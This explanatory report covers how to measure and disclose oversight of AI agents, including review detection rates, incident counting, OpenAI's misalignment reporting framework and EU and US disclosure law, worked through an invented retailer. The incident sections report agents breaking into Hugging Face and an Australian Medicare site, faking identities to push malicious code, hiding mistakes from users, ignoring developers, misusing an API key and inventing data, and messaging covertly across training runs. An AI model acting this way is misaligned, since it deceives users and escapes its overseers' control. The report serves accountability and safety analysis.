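The evidence on approval fatigue supports Anthropic's objection to blanket rules. In one test that Anthropic has used to support Claude Code's auto mode, people caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier caught it 89% of the time. The test measures detection rates, but it covers only one kind of planted error and comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode.

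But there is little good evidence that being able to intervene is enough. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could inspect and change the code at any time, yet they left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. The developers in the interview study could watch their agents work but mostly didn't. One of their shortcuts was to treat the plan as a record of the work, so approving a plan is also a weak safeguard if the agent departs from it. Participants in the experiment did readily notice defects that made a check fail. The ability to intervene therefore seems most useful when something alerts the person, in which case safety also depends on how many errors the alert misses.

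The claim that using agents erodes skill is plausible but less well supported. Much of the evidence comes from people's own accounts or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects. But the study had 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and it didn't follow them over months. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

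For the invented retailer, requiring approval of large refunds is reasonable. It takes about 167 hours of clerks' time a month and stops 36 wrong payments, worth about 10,800 euros. Approving the other 490,000 lookups and messages at ten seconds each would take about 1,360 hours. Eight people would have to work full time, each reviewing nearly 3,000 mostly harmless actions a day, and I doubt they would stay alert for long.

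Choosing how to review the 8,000 small refunds is harder. The retailer could randomly assign half of them to individual approval and half to hourly batch review before payment. It would plant the same kinds of errors in both groups and compare how many the clerks stop per hour of review.

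## Counting and reporting incidents

Some of an agent's mistakes get past every reviewer and are discovered only later, when a customer complains or someone searches the logs. An organisation has to decide which of these mistakes qualify as incidents before it can publish a count. The usual test is whether the agent exceeded its authorised scope or caused harm, but without a threshold for harm, two people could arrive at very different counts for the same month.

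### What to count

At the invented retailer, the agent closes about 12,000 cases a month wrongly. Most of these errors probably cause some loss to the customer or the retailer, so nearly all would be incidents under a loose definition. If the retailer counts only the wrong large refunds it paid, it has about 24 incidents a month. If it also counts near misses, meaning the 36 wrong refunds that clerks stopped, the total is about 60.

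Near misses are worth recording because they may have avoided harm only by luck. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. People outside the test prevented the harm, including the maintainer, who refused the code. A definition of an incident that required harm would exclude this event.

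But a near miss can also show that a safeguard worked, so it shouldn't go into the same total as an incident that did damage. If the retailer's clerks stopped 50 of the 60 wrong refunds instead of 36, the combined total would still be 60, even though harmful incidents would have fallen from 24 to 10.

The count also depends on the unit. Across the Institute's whole evaluation, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which a report could count as 19 incidents, 10 or one. Because the number of runs is known, readers can calculate that about 8% of them included such actions. Few other incident reports allow this. The rate doesn't apply to everyday use, because the Institute had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid count one departure from a rule, by one agent or a coordinated group, as one incident, however often it recurs. By that method,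 the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is a single incident, although about 700 OpenAI agents took part.

### Searching harder finds more

Suppose the invented retailer counts how many times each quarter its agent does something it has no authority to do, such as opening the wrong customer's record or changing a delivery address without being asked. It learns of 30 such events from complaints. It then audits its logs and finds 20, of which 6 were already known from complaints, bringing the total to 44 (30 + 20 − 6). The count has risen by almost half, although the agent hasn't changed. A competitor with an identical agent and no audit would report 30 and look safer.

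In a similar case in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into a non-public part of an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learnt of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Without that review, the company might have continued to count no incidents in Australia.

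The review was still finding cases in the autumn. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI said on 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) puts the number notified by 26 September at more than 100. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.

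These figures count organisations, not incidents. One agent may have affected several websites, and several agents the same website. OpenAI's criteria for a notice were also fairly broad, and included getting round security controls, making a service less available, and "agent spam", which means posting material that a website's owner may have to clean up. The rise from dozens to more than 100 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's agents were behaving worse in September than in June.

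Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first report on its models' break-ins during cyber tests covered three, and a later review found a fourth that the initial scan of transcripts had missed.

A low count may mean that an agent is safe or that nobody looked properly. To help readers tell the difference, an organisation can publish which logs it searched, what share of the agent's activity they cover, and how many planted incidents the search found. A falling count is reasonably good evidence of improvement if the search stayed the same or became more thorough.

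### Estimating the incidents nobody found

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. At the invented retailer, complaints had revealed 6 of the 20 incidents that the audit found, or 30%. If complaints reveal 30% of all incidents, and they revealed 30, the total is about 100:

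estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100

The retailer knows of 44, so about 56 remain unseen.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an incident's chance of appearing in the audit doesn't depend on whether anyone complained about it. In practice, conspicuous incidents are often easier to find by either route. For example, a wrong delivery address annoys the customer and leaves a clear entry in the log. The searches then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also miss a whole class of incidents that neither search will find, such as when the agent opens the wrong customer's record and the log doesn't show whose record it should have been.

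The estimate can also be too high. If the auditors skipped half the cases that the complaints team had already handled, the two groups might have only 3 incidents in common instead of 6. If the auditors still found 20 in total, the estimate would double to 200. Choosing the cases to audit at random, without looking at the complaints, avoids this problem and removes some of the bias towards conspicuous cases.

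Because the overlap is so small, the estimate is also sensitive to chance. The 95% interval for 6 out of 20 is about 15% to 52%, which puts the total between about 60 and 200. The retailer should publish 44 as its count and 100 as a rough estimate, with that range. The estimate is still useful because even the bottom of the range is well above 44.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The definition doesn't require harm, so a near miss can qualify.

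Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to disclose it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | needs more technical review | 12 business days |
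| Larger investigation | complex, generally involving third parties | no fixed deadline |

The firm targets apply to the simpler cases. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Allowing more time for such a case is reasonable, since publishing details of a security hole before its owner has fixed it could help attackers. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it hasn't set a deadline for that either.

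If managers decide against publication, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership, but the final decision remains inside the company. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI can also keep some cases to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework still improves on OpenAI's earlier practice. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as admitting that it often waited until it could report several cases together, or put them in the system card for a new model. Earlier in September, researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents were using a German wiki page as a message board before the company had disclosed it.

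The first six reports cover these cases:

- An unreleased model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including one to ignore messages from developers.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes to hide mistakes from the user.
- A model used an exposed API key (a code that gives software access to a service) without authorisation, then invented the figures it had failed to retrieve.
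- Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, in one case to create a source they could cite.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software repository.
- Agents sharing a workbook uploaded it to public websites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

OpenAI warned that these reports don't indicate how often misalignment occurs. They also aren't a full list of the incidents it knew about, since none of the six covers the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for weeks by 16 September.

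For one of the six, OpenAI gave figures for two models. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI detected concealment of this kind in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. The fall to about an eighth is encouraging, but like a fall in an override rate, it might mean that the monitor caught a smaller share of the concealment. To rule that out, OpenAI would need to show that its detection rate was the same for both models.

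### Three dates for each incident

An incident has three dates: when it happened, when the organisation found it, and when the organisation disclosed it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour observed in the last six months. The earliest upload of a file for citation was in October 2025, eleven months before publication, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI discovered the upload on 25 May 2026, so it falls within the six months only if "observed" means "discovered".

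Incidents can acceptably be counted by the date they happened or the date they were found, but either choice distorts the trend. If the invented retailer uses the date they happened, the latest quarter will nearly always look best, because there has been less time to find its incidents. If it uses the date they were found, one thorough audit can make a good quarter look bad. Publishing both dates for each incident lets readers sort them either way.

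The date below for the Hugging Face breach comes from Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The other dates come from Mediafax, The Indian Express, The Straits Times and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

| Incident at OpenAI | Happened | Found | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| File uploaded to create a citation | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
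| Exposed API key | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Instructions in summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Medicare statistics | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | late September 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |

The time between an incident and its discovery depends on how well the organisation monitors its agents, and the time between discovery and disclosure depends on its willingness to publish. OpenAI discovered the API key case after ten days and disclosed it 114 days later. In the citation case, most of the delay came before discovery, so a faster publication process would have helped much less.

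### Telling the people affected

Telling the victim about an incident and telling the public are separate disclosures. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by writing to a publicly listed email address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that staff check that inbox once a day. The public learnt of the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later in September.

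OpenAI apologised for the breaches and for its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company had waited to finish its internal investigation and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. This goes further than the September framework, which sets no deadline for complex cases involving third parties.

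Early notices may be wrong. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic also revised its explanation of its own models' break-ins. In both cases, the explanation of why the agents acted changed, but the finding that they had done so did not. A first notice could therefore cover which systems the agent reached and when, and leave the cause for later.

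Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta say it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The main failure in this case was the late notice to the public, while in the Australian case it was the late notice to the victim. A report that gives a single "disclosure date" could hide either delay. If a company publishes incidents only after reporters ask, its public count also depends on what reporters happen to find. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have all reported similar incidents months after the fact.

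### What the law requires

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report these break-ins, according to Fischer and Presta, so the American rules come mainly from state laws, which apply to developers of the most advanced models. The EU AI Act duty compared here, to report serious incidents, applies only to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, though the Act places other duties on deployers. None of these four reporting duties applies to a business that only deploys an agent, like the invented retailer.

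| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | essentially the same | 72 hours | from the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | essentially the same | 72 hours | from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "serious incidents" | without undue delay | in force |

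Most categories in California's definition require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about hiding mistakes come closest to this category, but inventing historical data is far from catastrophic. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met the American definition.

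The European definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these, and, on OpenAI's account, neither did the Medicare breach, which exposed no personal health records. The European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, which would cover many of the 2026 cases.

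A narrow definition spares regulators thousands of trivial reports, but it also means they mostly hear about a problem after someone has been hurt. A shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that fall outside the definition. California's deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its logs doesn't have to report the incidents in them.

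OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, the latest development in Fischer and Presta's article of 30 November 2026. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. If it didn't, other developers may decide it is safer not to report doubtful cases, and the Office would then receive fewer reports even if incidents became more common. But if the Office accepted any report without question, companies could satisfy it with very little information. A binding list of reportable events would reduce both problems.

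### How disclosure shapes a public database

Because the law requires so little, most of what the public knows comes from companies that choose to publish, and from researchers, victims and reporters. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present a database of 487 such disclosures from 2022 to September 2026. They recorded how each event became public and whether it caused real harm:

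| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosed so that it could be fixed | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% mostly reflects how many records reached the Registry by each route, and is not the chance that an agent incident causes harm. If security researchers published another 285 vulnerabilities and demonstrations like those already in the Registry, the harmful share would fall to about 24% without agents becoming any safer.

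A single publisher can noticeably change the share of incidents recorded as harmful. Kumar and colleagues also looked at the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, of which 81 (24%) involved real harm. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them harmful. Without that website, the share rises to 31%.

The Registry also can't show how many incidents are missing. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, but they warn against using duplicates to estimate the number of undisclosed events, because their sources overlap and aren't random samples. A news story often leads to an entry in another database, so many duplicates come from the same original discovery. The calculation used for the retailer's complaints and audit would therefore be unreliable here.

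The same problem affects comparisons of human oversight. Among the 336 records, harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those with agents that needed a person's approval. Vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm, made up 23 of the 25 records with approval but only 26 of the 59 with fully autonomous agents. Approval may well prevent some harm, but a company couldn't use these figures to prove that or to show how much.

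Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in how serious the problem looks. They disclose this, and their warnings against using the Registry to estimate risk count in their favour. They also point out that successful safeguards seldom lead to a public report. When a clerk at the invented retailer stops a wrong refund, nobody outside the company hears about it, so even an excellent record of prevention would not appear in the Registry.

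## Writing the statement for users and for regulators

The invented retailer now has figures on how often its customer-service agent is right, how much of the agent's work people check, how many errors those people catch and how many incidents have been discovered. EU and Californian AI law would require it to publish almost none of these figures. US consumer law wouldn't require it to publish them either, but it limits what a company can claim if it advertises.

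### What the law requires

The main rules put different duties on developers and deployers:

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must disclose | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | developers of high-risk systems | instructions for use, including accuracy, limits and oversight measures | deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | deployers of high-risk systems | that they use the system at work or in certain decisions about people | workers and the people affected | the same dates |
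| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | developers of systems that talk to people | that the person is dealing with AI | users | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | developers of the most advanced models | reports on their models and on catastrophic risk | the public and the state | 1 January 2026 |
| US rule on advertising claims | any advertiser | nothing specific, but it needs evidence for its claims | consumers | already in force |

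Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk because of either its role in a product that EU safety law already covers or its use in one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats a customer-service agent that pays refunds as high-risk only if a company connects it to credit or insurance decisions. The three articles therefore wouldn't apply to the invented retailer or its supplier, but privacy law would still cover the personal data in customers' orders and messages.

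The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The articles are still a useful checklist for companies they don't bind. In the European Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 13* requires the developer to tell deployers the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used, what could affect that accuracy, foreseeable risks, and any planned changes. Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence,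 training and authority, to monitor the system and to keep its logs for at least six months.

None of these articles sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to publish one. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's measures of performance, including accuracy, suit agents poorly. They seem right about accuracy at least, since the invented retailer could enter 80%, 85% or 68% as its agent's "level of accuracy". The duty to name the metric therefore matters as much as the duty to give the number.

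Article 50 does cover the retailer's agent. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a system that holds a two-way exchange directly with people must inform them, from the start of the first interaction, that it is AI, unless this is obvious. The developer, as the system's provider, has this duty and must design the notice into the system. But if the retailer had the agent built for it and ran it under its own name, the Act could treat the retailer as the provider. Deployers have other duties under Article 50, on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and some published text. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

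#### SB 53 and statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who must publish a transparency report. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that large developers must disclose the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. About every three months, they must also send the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. This reporting requirement covers laboratories that both develop and deploy their agents.

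The law forbids these developers from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that large developers may not make them about their frameworks either. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. One objection in a forum discussion, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. That is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but it is less of a problem for the reports, because a developer can't comply by leaving them blank and the exemption protects honest mistakes.

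#### Evidence for advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, has a broader rule that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it (FTC, 1984). The rule covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states, and a company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove its claim. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on what it would cost to obtain and how much harm a false claim could do. The rule applies to whoever advertises, whether developer or deployer.

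The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about those capabilities. The rule would apply to the fictional retailer only if it advertised to American consumers, but any company can check a draft against it.

### The user's version

The invented retailer could show its customers this:

> You are chatting with an AI agent. It can look up your orders, answer questions and pay refunds. Out of every 100 cases in September 2026, it settled about 68 correctly, passed 20 to our staff and got about 12 wrong. A member of staff approves large refunds before we pay them. Nobody checks small refunds or refusals unless you ask. We don't publish the limit for a large refund, because fraudsters could stay below it. You can reach a person at any time by typing "person" or calling the number on your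 order confirmation.

The three numbers add up to 100, so customers can see the chance of a wrong answer without any arithmetic. The retailer left out the margin of error because two points either way would hardly change what a customer does. The sentence about refusals matters most to customers whose claims the agent has rejected, since the clerks see only refunds that the agent proposes to pay.

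The retailer also left out its reviewers' detection rate, because when a clerk misses a refund that is too generous, the retailer loses money, not the customer. Explaining planted errors would also have taken up much of the statement.

Before publishing, the retailer could show the draft to a few dozen customers and ask how many cases in 100 they think the agent gets wrong. If many of them answer "none" or "32", it should rewrite the sentence.

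### The regulator's version

A regulator needs enough detail to recalculate each figure or ask for the records behind it. The document should start with the supplier's name, the version of the agent and its model, the tools it can use, the exact refund limit and the date of the last change. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's developer should begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. The same inventory would suit a deployer. The retailer should also name the manager responsible for the figures.

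The invented retailer's figures follow. All are for September 2026 except the count of unauthorised actions.

| Figure | Definition | Denominator | Period | Grader | Uncertainty | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% closed | agent closed the case without staff, contractors or the supplier | 100,000 cases | September | system logs | full count | includes wrong closures |
| 68% resolved correctly | closed, and still correct under company policy after 30 days | 100,000 cases | September, followed up to the end of October | retailer's reviewers, on 1,000 random closed cases | 66% to 70% | too high if clerks quietly fixed errors; too low if policy reserved some cases for staff |
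| 98% scanned | software inspected the action | 500,000 actions | September | system logs | full count | covers no refunds; searches only for card numbers and abusive language |
| 20% approved by a person | clerk approved or rejected the refund before payment | 10,000 refunds | September | payment system | full count | covers no refusals; 400,000 euros went out unchecked |
| 40 overrides | clerk rejected, changed or reversed the refund | 2,000 large refunds | September | clerks; a second reviewer agreed with 36 | full count | does not measure the agent's errors |
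| 60 errors caught | clerk stopped a planted wrong refund | 100 planted errors | September | retailer's test team | 50% to 69% | clerks caught 45 of 50 wrong amounts but only 15 of 50 refunds for unreturned goods |
| 44 unauthorised actions | agent did something it had no authority to do | about 1.5 million actions | July to September | complaints team and auditors | true total perhaps 60 to 200 | logs can't reveal some kinds |
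| Not measured | errors in small refunds | 8,000 small refunds | none | none | unknown | random check of 400 planned for December |

"Full count" means that the figure has no sampling error, but it can still be wrong if the logs are incomplete. The entries under "known gaps" are more useful when they give the direction of the likely error, as the entry for the 68% does, because a regulator can then judge whether the figure is more likely to make the retailer look too good or too bad. The retailer includes the last row because it pays out 400,000 euros a month in small refunds and doesn't know how many are wrong. Without that row, a regulator might assume that the 68% or the 60 of 100 covered those refunds.

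The retailer's two documents must not contradict each other. The retailer can leave figures out of the short version, but if it tells customers that "a member of staff approves large refunds", the table shouldn't show that staff approve only some of them.

### Claims the evidence supports

The retailer can claim that its agent resolved 68% of cases correctly in September, but not that it "resolves 80% of cases". Under the American rule, the retailer would need evidence for the claim as customers reasonably understand "resolved", and its evidence supports only the 68% figure. It could accurately say that the agent "closed 80% of cases without staff", but few customers would find that useful.

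"A person approves refunds above the threshold" is also supported, because the payment system won't release a large refund without a clerk's decision. "Human oversight of all actions" is false, since clerks see only the large refunds.

"Carefully reviews" would be a stronger claim than "approves", and the payment log alone couldn't support it. The retailer could borrow the definition of human review in the Commission's guidance on labelling published text. That definition requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance deliberately, and it excludes superficial or purely procedural checks. To show that its reviews meet this definition, the retailer would need evidence such as review times and the results of its planted-error test.

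The third pair concerns errors. "Reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors" describes a test that the retailer ran and can document. "A 2% error rate" is unsupported, because 2% is the override rate. The retailer estimates an error rate of about 3%, and only for large refunds. Even "our reviewers catch 60% of errors" is a slight overstatement, because real errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

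A correct figure can also mislead when a company applies it to the wrong kind of work. Workado advertised software for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and that the model had been trained to classify only academic text effectively. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. If the invented retailer's supplier had tested the agent only on questions about late parcels, the retailer couldn't use the result to advertise how well the agent handles refunds.

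The retailer also can't publish the 68% on 1 October, because its reviewers follow cases for 30 days. Under the American rule, it must have its evidence before it publishes. Evidence gathered later doesn't make up for not having it then, even if the number turns out to be right, although the agency may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

Plans need different wording from facts. Holland & Knight's (2026) advice on marketing claims warns that a present-tense claim needs evidence about the present, while a statement about something still in development may carry a different risk. The retailer can write that it plans to check 400 small refunds in December, but not that it "monitors small refunds". It should probably avoid the word "safe", because the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence for claims about a product's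 safety features, and a month of refund data is unlikely to qualify.

### What to withhold and how to mark it

SB 53 allows developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as ZwillGen, another law firm, explains. A retailer would have similar reasons to redact, on a smaller scale, and would also want to protect the privacy of its customers and staff.

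Publishing the refund limit would help fraudsters, but a customer with a small claim has a fair interest in knowing that nobody will check it. As a compromise, the user's version discloses that small refunds go unchecked but omits the amount. This protection is weak because a fraudster could find the limit by trial and error. The retailer therefore still has to watch for repeated small claims. The case for withholding details of the planted errors is stronger, because the next test would be worthless if clerks knew what to look for.

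Publishing the detection rate could also compromise an employee's privacy. One full-time clerk could review nearly all the large refunds, in which case "60 of 100" would show how well an identifiable person did the job. The retailer could divide the work among several clerks and publish only their combined result, which would also make the test less dependent on one person's skill.

Trade secrecy can justify withholding how a supplier built its agent or what the retailer pays for it. It is a poor reason to withhold how often the agent is wrong, even if the figure is embarrassing, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to build a rival agent.

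The retailer should mark each omission where the information would have gone. It should use separate labels for things it never measured, results it withheld, information the supplier wouldn't provide, and questions that don't apply, because a blank cell could mean any of these. When the retailer withholds a result, it should also give the reason and state whether a regulator can see the result and whether the published totals include it. For example: "We withheld the refund limit for security reasons but supplied it to the regulator. All totals include refunds above and below the limit." The sentence about totals matters because a company could otherwise redact its worst cases and also drop them from its averages.

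### What the supplier hasn't told the retailer

A deployer can count its agent's actions but often can't tell why the agent took them. The invented retailer doesn't know what data the model learned from, how the supplier tested it, or what has gone wrong at other shops. If the supplier rents the model from a third company, it may not know all of this either. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps in knowledge, and that rules based on developers' disclosures don't solve the problem of responsibility divided among several companies.

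If the agent were high-risk, Article 13 would entitle the retailer to some of this information. Because the agent isn't high-risk, the retailer has to ask for the information in the contract, and could use Article 13's list as a questionnaire. The retailer should also ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, and for a record of any work the supplier's staff do on the retailer's cases. Without that record, the retailer can't be sure that the 80% of cases were closed without human help.

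The statement should present anything the supplier provides as the supplier's claim, with a date, and keep it separate from the retailer's own measurements. In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, alleging among other things that it deceptively marketed "conversational AI" as able to replace human customer-service representatives. CFO Dive reports that, according to the complaint, entrepreneurs and small businesses lost roughly $19 million. Much of the case concerned promised earnings and refunds rather than the quality of the software, but a shop that repeated Air AI's claim in its own advertising would have needed its own evidence.

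An honest supplier's figures may still not apply to a new customer. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. In a second round, with better models and oversight tools, Claude did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Two offices are too few to establish a general rule, but the example is a good reason for the retailer to measure the agent on its own customers before publishing a number.

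### When the statement goes out of date

Suppose the supplier installs a new model on 1 December. The 68% then applies to an agent that is no longer in use. The detection rate may also be wrong, even with the same clerks, because the new model may make different mistakes. If it gets fewer amounts wrong but pays more refunds for unreturned goods, the clerks will catch a smaller share of its errors.

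The retailer needs a month of new cases and another 30 days of follow-up, so it can't replace the 68% figure until February. In the meantime, it should add a line such as "These figures describe the agent before 1 December 2026. We will publish new ones in February." It could shorten the gap by trying the new model on a random tenth of cases before the full switch.

Even then, the comparison may not settle whether the agent has become worse. With 1,000 closed cases checked before the change and 1,000 after, a difference of up to about 3 percentage points could be due to chance:

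1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

If accuracy fell by 3 percentage points, the 80,000 cases closed each month would include 2,400 more wrong outcomes. The retailer should therefore report "no clear change" and give the interval, rather than say "as accurate as before".

A new tool makes other parts of the statement wrong. If the agent gains the power to change delivery addresses, the retailer has to add this to the user's version on the first day and decide who checks those changes. A change of permissions can be simpler to report. If the retailer raises its refund limit so that clerks see 1,000 refunds a month instead of 2,000, coverage of refunds falls from 20% to 10% at once. The retailer can work that out without a new test, so it has no reason to delay publishing the new figure.

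Agents can also change without an update, for instance by building up memory. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift, and conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. Customers' requests change too, with more refund disputes in January than in December. The statement should therefore have an expiry date even if nothing seems to have changed. Three months would be reasonable for an agent that makes payments.

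Some changes affect which rules apply. If the invented retailer let its agent decide who may pay in instalments, this could count as a credit decision and make the agent high-risk. Under the EU's 2026 regulation, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. That gives companies a reason to describe a new model as a minor update, so a regulator should check how the agent's results and permissions changed, as well as the company's description.

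The retailer should keep every old version of the statement online, with its dates and a short list of what changed. It also needs to keep the records behind each version. Article 26's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short even to compare one September with the next.

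## Judging a published summary from outside

Most readers of an agent disclosure will never see the logs behind it. They can still find many faults by reading the document closely and comparing it with the company's earlier ones. Suppose the invented retailer publishes a one-page summary of how it oversees its customer-service agent. A reader could check it in this order:

1. Find the denominator. Rewrite each percentage as "this many of that many" and name the unit. If the retailer claims that its software "detected 95% of unauthorised actions", the 95% can only be a share of the actions that somebody found, because nobody knows the true total.
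2. Ask what the company left out. It may have excluded some agents, cases or months. It may also have left out figures that it must be able to calculate. If the retailer reports that clerks approve 20% of refunds, its payment system also holds the amounts, so it could have reported how much money went out unchecked.
3. See who graded the results. The grader might be the supplier, the retailer's own staff or an AI model. It matters whether the grader benefits from a good result and whether they saw the agent's answer before forming their own.
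4. Compare the definitions with those in the last report. In September, the retailer's clerks caught 60 of 100 planted errors: 90% of the 50 wrong amounts and 30% of the 50 refunds for unreturned goods. If the next test had 90 wrong amounts and 10 unreturned goods, the same clerks would catch 81 + 3 = 84 without having improved at all.
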